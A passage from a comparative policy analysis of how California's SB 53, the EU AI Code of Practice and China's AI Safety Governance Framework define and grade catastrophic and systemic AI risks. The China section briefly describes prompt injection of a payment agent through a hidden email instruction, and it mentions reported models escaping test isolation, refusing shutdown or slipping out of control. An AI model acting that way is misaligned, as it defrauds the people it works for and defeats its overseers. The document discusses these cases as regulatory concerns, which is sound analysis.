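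A separate section, 22757.16, provides that a loss in the value of equity is not damage to or loss of property. If an unsupervised agent steals $300 million from a bank and the bank's shares then lose $5 billion in value, only the $300 million counts. But an agent that transferred $1.2 billion of shares out of customers' accounts would have deprived the customers of property, whatever happened to the share price. The act does not define "equity", so it is unclear whether the rule would cover a digital token that gives its holder a share of a company's profits.

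### How the exclusions entered the bill

The bill had none of these exclusions when the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered it on 16 July 2025. According to the committee's July analysis, the Chamber of Commerce's coalition complained that the definition included dangers that already existed without advanced AI, such as ransomware attacks on infrastructure. The coalition wanted lawmakers to focus on marginal risk and to exclude, among other things, publicly available data and "nonmaterial contribution". Two of the eventual exclusions closely match those requests.

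LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records amendments on 17 July, 2 September and 5 September. The committee printed the July amendments in full, and they did not add the exclusions to the definition, so the exclusions must have come in September. The committee's September analysis lists the exemptions for public information, equity and federal activity among changes made "to address opposition concerns". It does not identify which objector wanted which exemption, and its list omits the software exclusion.

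Other changes to the definition left out more harms. The July text covered harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", and the coalition objected that the last two terms vastly expanded the bill. The enacted law keeps only the single incident, which makes it harder to argue that a long series of separate frauds should count together. Lawmakers also dropped a model's ability to "assist in a cyberattack", which would have included attacks that people direct, and any serious or violent felony, which in California includes arson. They did not grant the coalition's request to leave out blackmail, theft by deception and cyber threats.

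Supporters did not publicly complain about the exclusions at the bill's last committee hearing, on 11 September. In the transcript, CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), Adam Billen of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, said that the final amendments came from negotiations with the governor's administration and other stakeholders, and he presented the result as a consensus. The committee's staff gave the clearest account of what was lost, but the two losses they noted do not concern the causal test or the exclusions. The bill no longer required independent audits, which the governor's working group had emphasised, and no longer protected contractors, such as outside testers, who report a danger.

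Asked at the hearing about the worst scenarios, Wiener mentioned models that had tried to get children to kill themselves. He called this catastrophic for the family and said it might or might not fall within the bill's definitions. The enacted text almost certainly does not cover it, because each death would be a separate incident.

### The wider definition for whistleblowers

The Labor Code defines catastrophic risk more widely, to cover any foundation model, but uses the same causal words and exclusions. Wiener told the hearing that the whistleblower protections were meant to reach smaller models. The employer must still be a frontier developer, however, so these provisions don't protect staff at a company that has only trained small models.

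As a result, employees may report some risks that their company does not have to assess. SB 53 does not require a frontier developer to publish an assessment of a small biology model below the computing threshold. But the law could still protect an employee responsible for managing such risks who told the Attorney General about the model, if they had reasonable cause to believe that the model posed a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk.

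The whistleblower protection is narrower than the definition of catastrophic risk in one respect, because it refers to health or safety. A foreseeable $2 billion theft by an unsupervised model could be a catastrophic risk, but it might not endanger anyone's health or safety. An employee who reported it would have a stronger claim to protection if they also had reasonable cause to believe that the company had broken SB 53's transparency rules, for example by making a misleading statement about the risk.

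The Labor Code also defines a critical safety incident slightly more broadly than the Business and Professions Code. It includes a theft of model weights that leads only to property damage. The Business and Professions Code includes a theft of weights only if it causes death or bodily injury or meets one of the other definitions. The wider definition does not require the company to report anything more to the state, but it affects who can count as a protected employee, because the Labor Code protects people whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

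## European Union: deciding whether a risk is systemic and whether it is acceptable

SB 53 has fixed figures, whereas the EU's rules require two decisions. A provider first decides whether a risk is systemic under the AI Act's definition. If it is, a provider that has signed the Code then decides whether the risk is acceptable.

### The legal definition

Under the Act's definitions, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 3*, a systemic risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale across the value chain. The Act's definition of "risk" sets no minimum probability or severity of harm.

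The value chain runs from the company that trains a model, through the businesses that build it into their products, to the people who use those products. If thousands of businesses have built the same model into recruitment tools and tax software, a flaw in the model can reach all their customers.

The impact on the market can be significant because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The reference to the EU market suggests that a harm felt only elsewhere would not count, but the reference does not limit the definition to economic losses.

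The main dispute is about the first condition. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities "recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models. On a strict reading of "specific", a risk counts only if it comes from something less advanced models cannot do. On a looser reading, a risk also counts if the most advanced models make an existing danger much worse. The Code's list favours the looser reading, because it covers dangers that existed long before AI, such as cyberattacks and propaganda.

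In their statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting asked the Commission to announce that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. Their request suggests the Commission had not settled the point when it published the Code in July 2025.

The risks covered by the definition also change as the technology advances. Suppose that only three models can find serious flaws in widely used software this year, but dozens of free models can do it two years later. Under a literal reading of the definition, the ability would no longer match those of the most advanced models, so the risk might stop being systemic just as more people became able to exploit it. This could matter for any risk other than the Code's four specified risks, which signatories must assess anyway.

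Some guidance comes from Recital 110 of the Act, one of the explanatory passages that courts use to interpret an EU law's articles but that do not create duties. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), a critique by the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, reports that the recital gives harmful bias, discrimination and harm to privacy as examples of risks. It also points out that, according to the Act, systemic risks increase with a model's reach as well as its capabilities, and concludes that providers should consider the scale of a model's effects and not only what is new about its abilities. But the Code's drafters cite the same recital as a basis for their four specified risks, which include neither discrimination nor privacy as a separate entry. The recital therefore supports considering such risks, but a risk must still be specific to high-impact capabilities.

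### How signatories identify systemic risks

Under Measure 2.1 of the Code, a signatory searches for risks that meet the definition and adds the four specified risks whatever it finds.

Signatories start by listing risks that the model might pose and that might be systemic. Appendix 1.1 gives five broad types, taken from the Act: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It also gives examples, from major accidents to threats to economic security, which signatories must draw on. They must consider what they know about the model and similar ones, including serious incidents and near misses, and information from the EU's AI Office. They must also use sources that do not depend on the model, such as research literature, incident databases or interviews with experts.

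In the Code's recitals, signatories accept that they should extrapolate from current trends in research and adoption, particularly where the science is too limited for a complete assessment. A signatory therefore could not leave a risk off its list merely because users haven't yet found a way to cause the harm.

The signatory then compares each candidate with the characteristics in Appendix 1.2. Three are essential, and they repeat the three conditions in the Act's definition. Six others are "contributing" characteristics, which make it more likely that a risk is systemic:

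- The risk increases with the model's capabilities, or may emerge at the frontier.
- It increases with the model's reach.
- It can materialise faster than people can respond.
- It can set off other systemic risks or a chain reaction.
- The harm is difficult or impossible to reverse.
- A small number of people or events can cause disproportionate harm.

The Code does not specify how many contributing characteristics a risk needs or how to weigh them. A risk with all six would still not qualify without the three essential ones. The first contributing characteristic, that the risk grows with model capability, also helps to interpret the Act. If every such risk were "specific" to high-impact capabilities, listing this growth as a separate contributing characteristic would add little. This is some evidence for a stricter reading of "specific", though the overlap may just be untidy drafting.

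Finally, the signatory considers where the risk might come from. Appendix 1.3 lists 37 possible sources: 14 capabilities, 10 tendencies in a model's behaviour, and 13 features of the model or its surroundings, such as its access to tools or its number of users. The list is not exhaustive, and a source is not itself a systemic risk. For example, the Code lists hallucination as one of the tendencies, while the Governance Framework lists it as a risk.

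After these steps, the signatory decides which candidate risks are systemic. It must then write scenarios showing how each systemic risk could lead to harm. Signatories must interpret unclear parts of the appendix in good faith, and a signatory that used a technicality to avoid assessing a serious danger would have difficulty meeting that standard.

### A worked example: leaks of personal data

A signatory might ask whether its new model could expose personal data on a large scale. This risk belongs on the initial list because privacy is a fundamental right and Appendix 1.1 names the protection of personal data as an example. Whether the risk is systemic depends on how the exposure would happen.

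In one version, the model repeats phone numbers and medical details memorised from its training data. In the other, the model acts as an agent, searching the web and comparing writing styles, photographs and old posts to identify the people behind millions of anonymous accounts. In this example, only the most advanced models can do the second task reliably.

| Characteristic | Model repeats memorised data | Agent identifies anonymous people |
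|---|---|---|
| Specific to high-impact capabilities (essential) | Probably not: older models do it too | Yes, on the assumption above |
| Significant impact on the EU market (essential) | Yes, if many people in the EU are affected | Yes, for the same reason |
| Can spread across the value chain (essential) | Yes: products built on the model could leak the same data | Yes: any product with web access could be used this way |
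| Increases with capability | Perhaps: a larger model may memorise more | Yes |
| Increases with reach | Yes | Yes |
| Materialises quickly | Usually not: details emerge one answer at a time | Yes: many copies can work at once |
| Sets off other harms | Possibly, such as fraud | Yes: blackmail, or attacks on dissidents |
| Hard to reverse | Yes | Yes |
| A few people can do great harm | To a limited extent | Yes: one user could expose a million people |

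The second version is systemic if the assumption is right. The first probably isn't, because it fails an essential condition, even though the leak might affect just as many people. The signatory might have to reconsider if its model memorised far more than earlier ones, because that would again raise the question of whether a much worse version of an old danger is "specific" to high-impact capabilities.

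The result also depends on how broadly the signatory describes the risk. If it writes only "leaks of personal data" and considers only memorisation, it will probably conclude that the risk is not systemic and never consider the second version. Outside evaluators might not catch the mistake, since under the Code they test the model for the systemic risks the signatory has identified. But the signatory has to document how it identified risks in its report to the AI Office, as CSET noted, so the office can ask why a risk is missing.

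A leak that fails the test can still break the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. But the GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous models, and CDT pointed out that, according to Europe's data protection authorities, whether a model is anonymous has to be decided case by case.

### Estimating the risk

Once a risk is on the list, Measure 3.4 requires the signatory to estimate the probability and severity of the harm, using methods that are at least state of the art. The estimate may be in words, such as a "moderate" or "critical" risk or an "unlikely" event with a "high" impact, or in numbers, such as a range of probabilities and a range of damage in euros.

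A signatory must therefore give some estimate of probability, even if it is only a word, whereas SB 53 lets developers leave the probability out of their published summaries. But two companies may mean different things by "unlikely". One might mean a 5% chance and the other a 0.01% chance.

### Tiers and the safety margin

Whether a risk is acceptable depends mainly on systemic risk tiers. Under Measure 4.1, signatories must define these tiers by what a model can do, and may add other measures, such as the model's behavioural tendencies or risk estimates. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. If tiers are unsuitable for a risk outside the four specified ones, signatories can use different criteria.

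Suppose a signatory tests the agent that identifies anonymous people, using 1,000 anonymous accounts whose owners have agreed to take part. The signatory sets the middle tier to start at 20% correct identifications and the high tier at 60%, and decides that a model in the high tier would be unacceptable without strong safeguards. Its new model identifies 55% of the owners. Without a safety margin, the model would be in the middle tier.

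The Code requires a margin because the test result may understate the risk. The testers may not have drawn out the model's best performance, better tools may improve its abilities after the test, and users may find ways around its safeguards. If the signatory allows a margin of ten percentage points, it must treat a new model that scores 50% or more as though it had reached the high tier, and apply the stronger safeguards. The Code does not set the size of the margin but requires it to be appropriate for the risk.

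A risk that reaches a high tier may still be acceptable if the model has the safeguards required for that tier. The signatory's framework has to describe those safeguards in advance, in general terms, for each tier. The signatory must also justify its criteria and decide whether each risk and the overall systemic risk are acceptable. A model that fell just short of the high tier for every risk might therefore still be unacceptable, but the Code has no formula for adding the risks together.

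The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) contained two requirements for risk tiers that Measure 4.1 of the final Code lacks. Signatories had to define, for each risk, at least one tier at which it would be unacceptable, potentially in the absence of safeguards. Where possible, they also had to define tiers on a fixed scale so that others could compare companies. But the second draft let companies define tiers by expected harm alone, so a signatory could have used a figure like California's 50 casualties. Under the final Code, a casualty figure can only supplement a measure of capability.

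The change is practical because a company can test what a model does before release but can only guess how many people it might hurt. The loss of a common scale is harder to defend, because a regulator comparing two companies' tiers may find that they measure different things.

### When the risk is unacceptable

Under Measure 4.2, signatories may go ahead with developing a model, putting it on the market or using it only if they have found its systemic risks acceptable. The duty covers models that a company trains and uses internally as well as those it sells. The duty also applies if a signatory can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable, for example because an upgrade due next month would take the model into a higher tier.

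In that case the signatory must act before proceeding. It might hold the model back, restrict who can use it or withdraw it from the market, as necessary. It then repeats the assessment with the new safeguards. The duty not to proceed comes from the Code. CSET lists four duties in the Act: to evaluate models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep models secure. A provider that hasn't signed the Code must still meet those four duties, but it has not promised to stop.

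A signatory doesn't need independent evaluators to test a new model for a risk if the model is no more dangerous in that respect than a "safe reference model". The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor differences that don't materially increase the risk, and must present no materially different scenario for harm. The exemption saves work on small updates, but a model that was on the market before the Code came out can serve as the reference without having gone through the Code's full assessment. The signatory must know the older model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable, but these conditions are weaker than a completed assessment.

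### How discrimination left the compulsory list

The second draft, from December 2024, listed five compulsory risks. Four were roughly the same as those on the final list, and the fifth was large-scale illegal discrimination, for example by models in automated systems that make important decisions about people. Signatories also had to consider a second group of risks, including infrastructure failures, invasions of privacy and environmental damage.

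The drafters said they chose the five risks by considering the Act's definition, the nature of each risk, whether major international guidance recognised it, whether a model's provider could assess it, and whether anyone had already shown how to do so. The last three considerations are not among the characteristics in the final Code, but they help to explain its list. A risk that companies already knew how to test for was more likely to be put on the compulsory list than an equally serious one that was harder to measure.

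The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) asked signatories to select the systemic risks "significant enough to warrant further assessment and mitigation". It took discrimination off the compulsory list and, according to CDT, placed it on an optional list with privacy, on the grounds that other parts of the AI Act and other laws, including the GDPR and the EU's rules for digital platforms, dealt with them better.

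CDT answered that these laws leave gaps. Most of the AI Act's protections for fundamental rights apply to finished AI systems, and many systems built on a powerful model fall outside the high-risk categories. Even where the protections apply, the company that built the system must address only the risks it can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by providing information. If the underlying model is biased, that company usually can't retrain it. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the Digital Markets Act doesn't require an assessment of fundamental rights.

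The reply is persuasive about the gaps in other laws, but such a gap does not make a risk systemic under the AI Act. CDT therefore also argued that some risks to rights do come from high-impact capabilities. It cited research finding that larger models could be more prejudiced against speakers of African American English, even as they understood the dialect better. This risk can grow with scale, so it would satisfy the Code's first contributing characteristic, but whether it satisfies the essential one depends on how strictly one reads "specific".

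Civil society organisations and academics, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and ARTICLE 19, made a broader objection in a letter to the Commission (CDT, *Civil society's urgent warning*, 2025). They said that the third draft had turned an investigation of risks into an optional selection by companies. They also cited a letter from politicians who had negotiated the Act and thought the definition did not need to be narrowed further by severity. The politicians' letter is useful evidence of what some legislators intended, but a court would give more weight to the text they adopted.

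The civil society letter also shows how companies' existing practices influenced the draft. Supporters of the change had argued that it would make compliance easier because many companies already used similar safety frameworks. The letter said that only one of the frameworks the drafters cited made a meaningful attempt to address human rights and child sexual abuse material. It also raised the concern that the drafters were under heavy pressure to cut the Code down so that more companies would sign, although in the end Meta still refused to sign the final version.

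The drafters conceded part of the argument in the final text. Signatories now have to start from all five types of risk in the Act, and the examples are no longer just for "potential consideration". The examples include the environment, which CDT said the third draft had omitted. The list of sources also includes capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights", which was not in the second draft. But discrimination did not return to the compulsory list. A signatory must consider it, but need not take it further if they decide that it is not specific to high-impact capabilities.

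### Guidance since the Code

In a note in the European Commission's second draft of the voluntary Code, the AI Office said that systemic risk has to mean the same thing for every provider, including those that do not sign. It added that the criteria and lists might ultimately belong in its own guidelines, but the lists stayed in the Code.

DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, which runs to July 2026, lists no Commission guidelines devoted to identifying systemic risks. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines cover the scope of providers' obligations. In 2026 it issued guidelines on the transparency of certain AI systems and on the classification of high-risk systems, the latter still in draft.

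According to the European Commission, signatories have set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code consistently. The taskforce could bring companies closer to a shared reading of "specific" or of an appropriate safety margin. Formal guidance would have more effect, because signatories have agreed to interpret the Code in line with the AI Office's guidance on the Act. The office could therefore widen or narrow the range of risks they assess without amending the Code, as long as it stayed within the Act's definition of systemic risk.

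## China: placing a harm in the Governance Framework and grading it

To place a harm in the Governance Framework, readers ask where the risk arises, find the entry that describes it, and turn to the matching measures. A signatory of the EU's Code can stop assessing a risk once it has shown that the risk fails the legal test, but the Framework has no such test. Almost any harm from AI fits one of its entries, so being listed is weak evidence that a harm is serious. Seriousness depends on a separate grading step, which is much vaguer than the classification.

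### Finding the right entry

TC260 bases its three risk classes on three views of AI: a technology with weaknesses (inherent risks), a tool people can misuse (application risks), and an imitation of human intelligence that can disrupt society or even escape control (derivative risks).

Version 3.0 has 17 entries for inherent risks. Four concern models, three concern algorithms, seven concern data, and three concern the computing facilities and environment in which a model runs. The application class begins with groups for agents, embodied AI (AI in robots, vehicles and other machines that act physically) and network security. These groups add at least 11 entries, so at least 28 come before the first derivative risk.

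The table places some ordinary harms.

| Harm | Class | Closest entry in version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| A medical chatbot invents a drug dose | Inherent | Hallucination |
| Someone strips the safeguards from a published model | Inherent | Unreliable safety mechanisms |
| A foreign supplier withdraws AI software because of export controls | Inherent | Supply chain |
| An agent remembers the wrong bank details and keeps paying a stranger | Application | Agent memory |
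| A surgical robot misjudges a movement and injures a patient | Application | Embodied AI: physical execution |
| One warehouse robot fails and the whole fleet collides | Application | Embodied AI: group coordination |
| Data centres make it harder to meet climate targets | Derivative | Effects on the environment |

Many harms match several entries. For example, a purchasing agent might read an email containing a hidden instruction and pay a fraudster. This matches the inherent entry on injection attacks, because the model followed text that an attacker planted in its input. It also matches the application entry on reasoning and planning, because the attacker changed the agent's goal. If the company gave the agent wider payment powers than its job required, the entry on identity and permissions applies too.

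It makes sense to use all three entries, because each calls for a different fix. The developer can make the model harder to fool, and the company can reduce the agent's powers. But the classification doesn't determine who pays for the loss. Mondaq's *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）*, a law firm's article on agents, gives the example of a calendar invitation that makes an approval agent approve payments more readily. It warns that such a payment could lead to a dispute over whether the agent had authority to act for the company.

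A model that breaks out of a test environment can fall into all three risk classes. Its tendency to ignore rules is an inherent risk, and a box in that section mentions models that broke out of isolation and intruded into real outside systems. Its attack on outside systems is an application risk, under network security. If people could no longer control the model, that would be a derivative risk. Developers would probably start with the inherent risk, because they can test for that behaviour before release.

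### From the entry to the measures

The chapter on technical measures has one part for each class, in the same order as the classification. Another chapter covers governance measures, including regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can test new products under supervision with some tolerance for mistakes. According to OhmyNews, version 3.0 sets field-specific entry criteria for these sandboxes and conditions for exempting participants from liability.

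TC260 then gives separate guidelines for developing models, deploying applications, running them and using them. The surgical robot's manufacturer would look mainly at the guidelines on development and deployment, and the hospital at those on running and using the system.

Agents also have their own appendix, which OhmyNews compares to a company's procedures for managing staff. An organisation should give each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and have a person approve high-risk operations. When it retires an agent, it should cancel that agent's credentials and close any processes still running. If the company with the purchasing agent had required a person to approve payments to new accounts, it might have stopped the fraud even though the model had been fooled.

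Some measures are much more specific than others. In version 2.0, Sheehan and Singer found detailed responses to some dangers, such as keeping sensitive weapons data out of training sets. For open models, whose weights anyone can download, the text said only that developers should strengthen their assessment of how security flaws spread from one model to others. Sheehan and Singer called these measures unsatisfying but welcomed the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risk.

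Regular professional testing is also still lacking for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safeguards, according to Wang Zhiwei, an official at the internet regulator's data and technology centre. His remarks appear in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state broadcaster's report on version 3.0. In the same report, Li Yangchun, of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, described a system that combines companies' self-assessments with outside verification and spot checks by regulators. A company can therefore find the right entry and the right measure but have no agreed way to show that the measure works.

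### Version 1.0: two classes and four domains

TC260 wrote the first version to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of diplomatic proposals China made in 2023, according to SESEC's English edition, *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). SESEC is a European project that monitors Chinese standards.

Version 1.0 had only two classes, inherent and application risks. It divided application risks into four domains, which Asia Growth Partners' *AI Safety Governance Framework* lists as network, real-world, cognitive and ethical. It placed the possibility of AI becoming uncontrollable in the ethical domain, as a future risk.

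Accounts conflict on whether version 1.0 covered derivative risks. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes three types of risk there, including derivative risks such as job losses and AI that develops self-awareness beyond human control. But in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, the legal scholar who commented on the framework for state television, said that version 1.0 focused on inherent and application risks and that version 2.0 added derivative ones.

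Wen is right about the formal classes, and Geopolitechs is largely right about the subject matter. The first version included concerns about employment and uncontrollable AI as ethical risks within the application class. Chinese officials had therefore considered loss of control before the framework added derivative risks as a class in 2025.

### Version 2.0: derivative risks and more detail

Version 2.0 came out on 15 September 2025. The national computer emergency response centre led the drafting, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】《人工智能安全治理框架》2.0版發布* (2025), which reproduces much of the official notice. Besides the third class, this version added a method for grading risks and an appendix of principles for trustworthy AI.

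The second version also covered several existing subjects much more fully, including work, open models, weapons knowledge and loss of control. On work, Sheehan and Singer show that the first version referred only briefly and ambiguously to changing views of employment, fertility and education. The second warned directly of a significant fall in demand for traditional labour.

The advice on managing risks changed at least as much as the list of risks. In *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, Jiang (2025) described a shift from a static list of risks to a method covering a system's whole life. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* likewise reports that TC260 rewrote its safety guidelines for each stage. Geopolitechs counted more than 30 measures in them, such as checking outside tools for vulnerabilities before deployment and being able to restore an earlier version of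 a model.

### Version 3.0: agents and robots

The official notice on 新华网 describes version 3.0 as an update that keeps the existing approach of classifying risks, responding with technical measures and adding wider governance. Version 3.0 does keep all three risk classes. The largest structural change is in the application class, where agents and embodied AI now each have their own group.

Wen told state television that the change reflected a shift from technologies that mostly carried information about real life into cyberspace to agents whose actions in cyberspace can have physical consequences. TC260's preface similarly describes AI moving from answering questions to carrying out tasks. Version 2.0 had already covered agents, since the law firm's article draws on it to define them. In version 3.0, TC260 divided the subject into four risks (permissions, planning, tool use and memory) and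 added the appendix on managing them.

OhmyNews singles out another entry as the most notable, the one that treats supply cut-offs caused by export controls as an inherent risk. In that entry, listed among the risks to computing facilities, TC260 accuses certain countries of maliciously blocking the global AI supply chain. TC260 uses the "inherent" class for weaknesses in anything a model depends on, including its supply of chips, so the class can cover the effects of a foreign government's decision.

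However, Version 1.0 already had an entry on supply chains among its inherent risks, which warned that some countries might use export restrictions to cut off chips, software and tools. OhmyNews is right that the entry reflects China's dispute with the United States over technology, but it can't be a reaction to anything that happened between the second and third versions.

The table shows what changed in each version.

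| Version | Added | Moved or dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (9 September 2024) | Inherent risks; application risks in four domains | Nothing, as the first version |
| 2.0 (15 September 2025) | Derivative class; grading; principles for trustworthy AI; risks of open models; more on jobs, weapons knowledge and loss of control | Effects on social order and uncontrollable AI moved from the ethical domain to the derivative class |
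| 3.0 (14 September 2026) | Separate groups for agents and embodied AI; an appendix on managing agents; boxes on reported incidents | Agents, embodied AI and network security replaced the four domains at the head of the application class |

The boxes are a small change that makes the list easier to apply. A reader who doubts that a model would refuse to shut down can see which reported behaviour TC260 had in mind. OhmyNews mentions other boxes about social networks built for agents and about planting material online so that AI search tools repeat it.

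### How the grading works

A grade depends on setting, intelligence and scale of use. Developers and operators should match their measures to the grade. Version 2.0 used the same three factors, according to Sheehan and Singer.

Grading also dates from version 2.0, in 2025, although the official notice mentioned only that the drafters were exploring methods for it. OhmyNews lists a five-level scale among the 2026 additions, and the state broadcaster reports that version 3.0 puts more emphasis on grading.

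TC260 states the three factors without giving a number of deaths, sum of money or number of users. Neither OhmyNews nor Sheehan and Singer report any such figure, and Sheehan and Singer called the system "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic". The next table shows why the lack of figures matters by applying the factors to one model in three products.

| Product | Setting | Intelligence | Scale |
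|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot that recommends films | Low stakes | Answers questions | 50 million users |
| A controller for a chemical plant's valves | Dangerous if it fails | Acts on its own within limits | One plant |
| A research assistant for virologists | Sensitive | Plans long projects | 200 users |

The film chatbot ranks highest on scale and lowest on the other two factors, so its grade depends on how much weight scale carries. If the three factors had equal weight, the chatbot might get a grade close to the research assistant's. Most people would find that wrong, since one malicious virologist could do far more harm than millions of bad film recommendations. A sensible grader would give more weight to the setting, but would be using judgement rather than applying a rule.

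The example also shows that a Chinese grade applies to a particular system in a particular use, so the same model can have three different grades. California's definition instead concerns a single incident, and the EU's tiers depend mainly on the model's capabilities. The Chinese approach better distinguishes a film chatbot from a valve controller, but it gives less guidance to a developer who publishes a model without knowing how people will use it.

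A developer in that position may prefer its own scale. ITHome's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* describes a policy DeepSeek published in December 2026, with three levels based on how its models compare with the strongest open models and with the global frontier. As ITHome reports them, none of the levels depends on the setting or the number of users.

TC260 wants each industry's regulators to adapt the grading to their own fields. A standard for hospitals could define the setting by the kind of treatment, and one for banks by the value of the transactions. According to Sheehan and Singer, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on classifying and grading risks ten days after it released version 2.0.

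Agents may also fall under a second scheme, because the May 2026 policy on agents has its own framework for classifying and grading them, according to the law firm's article. The policy also sorts risks differently from the Governance Framework, into inherent, supply-chain and application-derived risks. A company might therefore classify a faulty plug-in in the same agent as a supply-chain risk under the policy and an inherent risk under the Governance Framework.

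### Chinese rules that do use numbers

China does grade some harms by number. The internet regulator's measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since 1 November 2025, include an annex that sorts incidents into four levels. These are the annex's main figures for data and money.

| Level of incident | People whose personal data leaks | Direct economic loss |
|---|---|---|
| Particularly serious | 100 million or more | 100 million yuan or more |
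| Serious | 10 million or more | 20 million yuan or more |
| Relatively serious | 1 million or more | 5 million yuan or more |
| General | Fewer than 1 million | Less than 5 million yuan |

Either figure alone is enough to place an incident at a level. The hours that critical infrastructure is out of action also count, and the annex has a general clause for other grave threats to national security, social order, the economy or the public interest. From the third level upwards, operators of critical infrastructure must report an incident within one hour, and most other network operators within four.

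The loss threshold for China's highest level is about $14 million, roughly a seventieth of California's $1 billion. If an unsupervised agent broke into a bank and caused $20 million in direct losses, the incident would reach China's highest level but be far too small to meet SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. The figures are not fully comparable, because China's determine how an operator must report a past incident, while SB 53's mostly determines which future risks a developer must assess.

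The incident measures and the Governance Framework serve different purposes. The measures apply to harm to networks, systems or data, whether or not AI caused it. A model explaining how to make a weapon would not be a cybersecurity incident, however dangerous the explanation. To grade a risk in advance using the annex, an operator would first have to guess how large the incident would be.

That difficulty explains why TC260 might avoid a casualty figure, but not why it gives no figures at all. A company usually knows how many people use its product, so TC260 could set numbers for the factor of scale, as the annex does for leaked data.

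### Whether the list shows concern about catastrophe

Sheehan and Singer, writing about version 2.0 for the Carnegie Endowment, saw growing concern about catastrophic risk. They pointed to the longer passages on weapons and loss of control, and to the appendix on trustworthy AI, which listed human control first. They also cited Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, who considered the discussion of extreme risks one of the most important updates and wrote that it brought existential risks into policy considerations.

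The other reading is that catastrophe is one item on a very broad list. OhmyNews argues that the United States sees the danger as technology escaping human control, while China sees it as technology escaping the order of the state and society. On this account, version 3.0 includes all the disasters that worry American lawmakers and adds ideological security, cultural diversity and much else. The trustworthy AI principles now include respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides, which have little to do with catastrophe.

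The two readings overlap more than they seem to. Sheehan and Singer themselves asked how the Communist Party ranks the nearly thirty risks in version 2.0. They noted that controlling politically sensitive content had been the main reason for China's binding AI rules, and they did not expect that to change.

Some of the apparent growth between the first two versions comes from rearrangement and added detail. Geopolitechs reports that version 1.0 already covered the danger of AI helping malicious people get nuclear or biochemical weapons knowledge, and it also covered uncontrollable AI. Still, TC260 expanded its treatment of these dangers in 2025 and wrote countermeasures, so it presumably decided that they deserved more work.

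Version 3.0 gives better evidence that TC260 is concerned with more than censorship and faulty products. TC260 says in the preface that AI has begun to show signs of improving itself, and that people should watch whether the speed and direction of its development will exceed human prediction and control. The principles call for timely action on risks to human survival, as well as risks to the public's rights, the public interest and national security. One of the five principles is about preventing loss of control.

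But the same principles make promoting innovation the "first priority", and the classification does not rank catastrophes above lesser harms. Hallucination is the first entry because models come first among the inherent risks, and derivative risks come last because they are furthest from the technology. In the Chinese text, application risks take up about six pages and derivative risks about two. The page counts are only rough evidence, since loss of control also appears in the other classes and a short passage can describe a grave danger.

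Grading doesn't supply the missing ranking of harms, because it ranks systems by their use. A company can use it to place a valve controller above a film chatbot, but not to decide whether a small chance of a terrorist attack matters more than the certain spread of illegal content.

Officials stress different parts of the list. In an article published the day before version 3.0, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, set out six risks from AI, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险* (2026). He listed threats to political security first, followed by cyberattacks, leaks of secrets, foreign technology monopolies, disruption of social governance and changes in warfare. None of the six headings in the newspaper's summary is about terrorists obtaining weapons from a model or people losing control of AI.

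Two days later Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that countries needed to strengthen safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control", and mentioned the new version of the framework (ETV Bharat, *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings*, 2026). Each man had reasons for his emphasis, since Chen's ministry is responsible for political security and Guo was answering a question about American researchers who had warned that AI might kill everyone. Neither statement shows how TC260 would rank its entries.

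Sheehan and Singer concluded that TC260 wrote version 2.0 mainly for a domestic audience, because the first version had led to Chinese standards and the regulator released the second at a national cybersecurity event rather than at the United Nations a week later. They also considered whether it was aimed mainly at foreigners, since it came with an official English translation and called for international cooperation. If it was, the passages on catastrophe might be diplomacy. Version 3.0 fits the same pattern, with an English text and a release at the same annual event.

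Standards and binding rules are better evidence of priorities than the list, because companies and regulators have to commit resources to them. By late 2025 China had put standards for labelling AI-generated content into effect, which fits its long-standing concern with information. The policy on agents followed in May 2026, and OhmyNews mentions a national standards document on agents' identities. Both deal with keeping agents under control, though a company would want much of this anyway to prevent ordinary fraud and accidents.

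The text therefore supports a modest version of Sheehan and Singer's view. TC260 treats catastrophe as a real possibility and has given it more attention over time, but has not ranked it above the other harms. TC260 also has not settled how to decide when a risk is catastrophic. The opening statement of principles in version 3.0 calls for active research into "consensus criteria" for responding to catastrophic AI risks, which implies that TC260 does not think such criteria exist yet.

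## Weapons and cyberattacks compared

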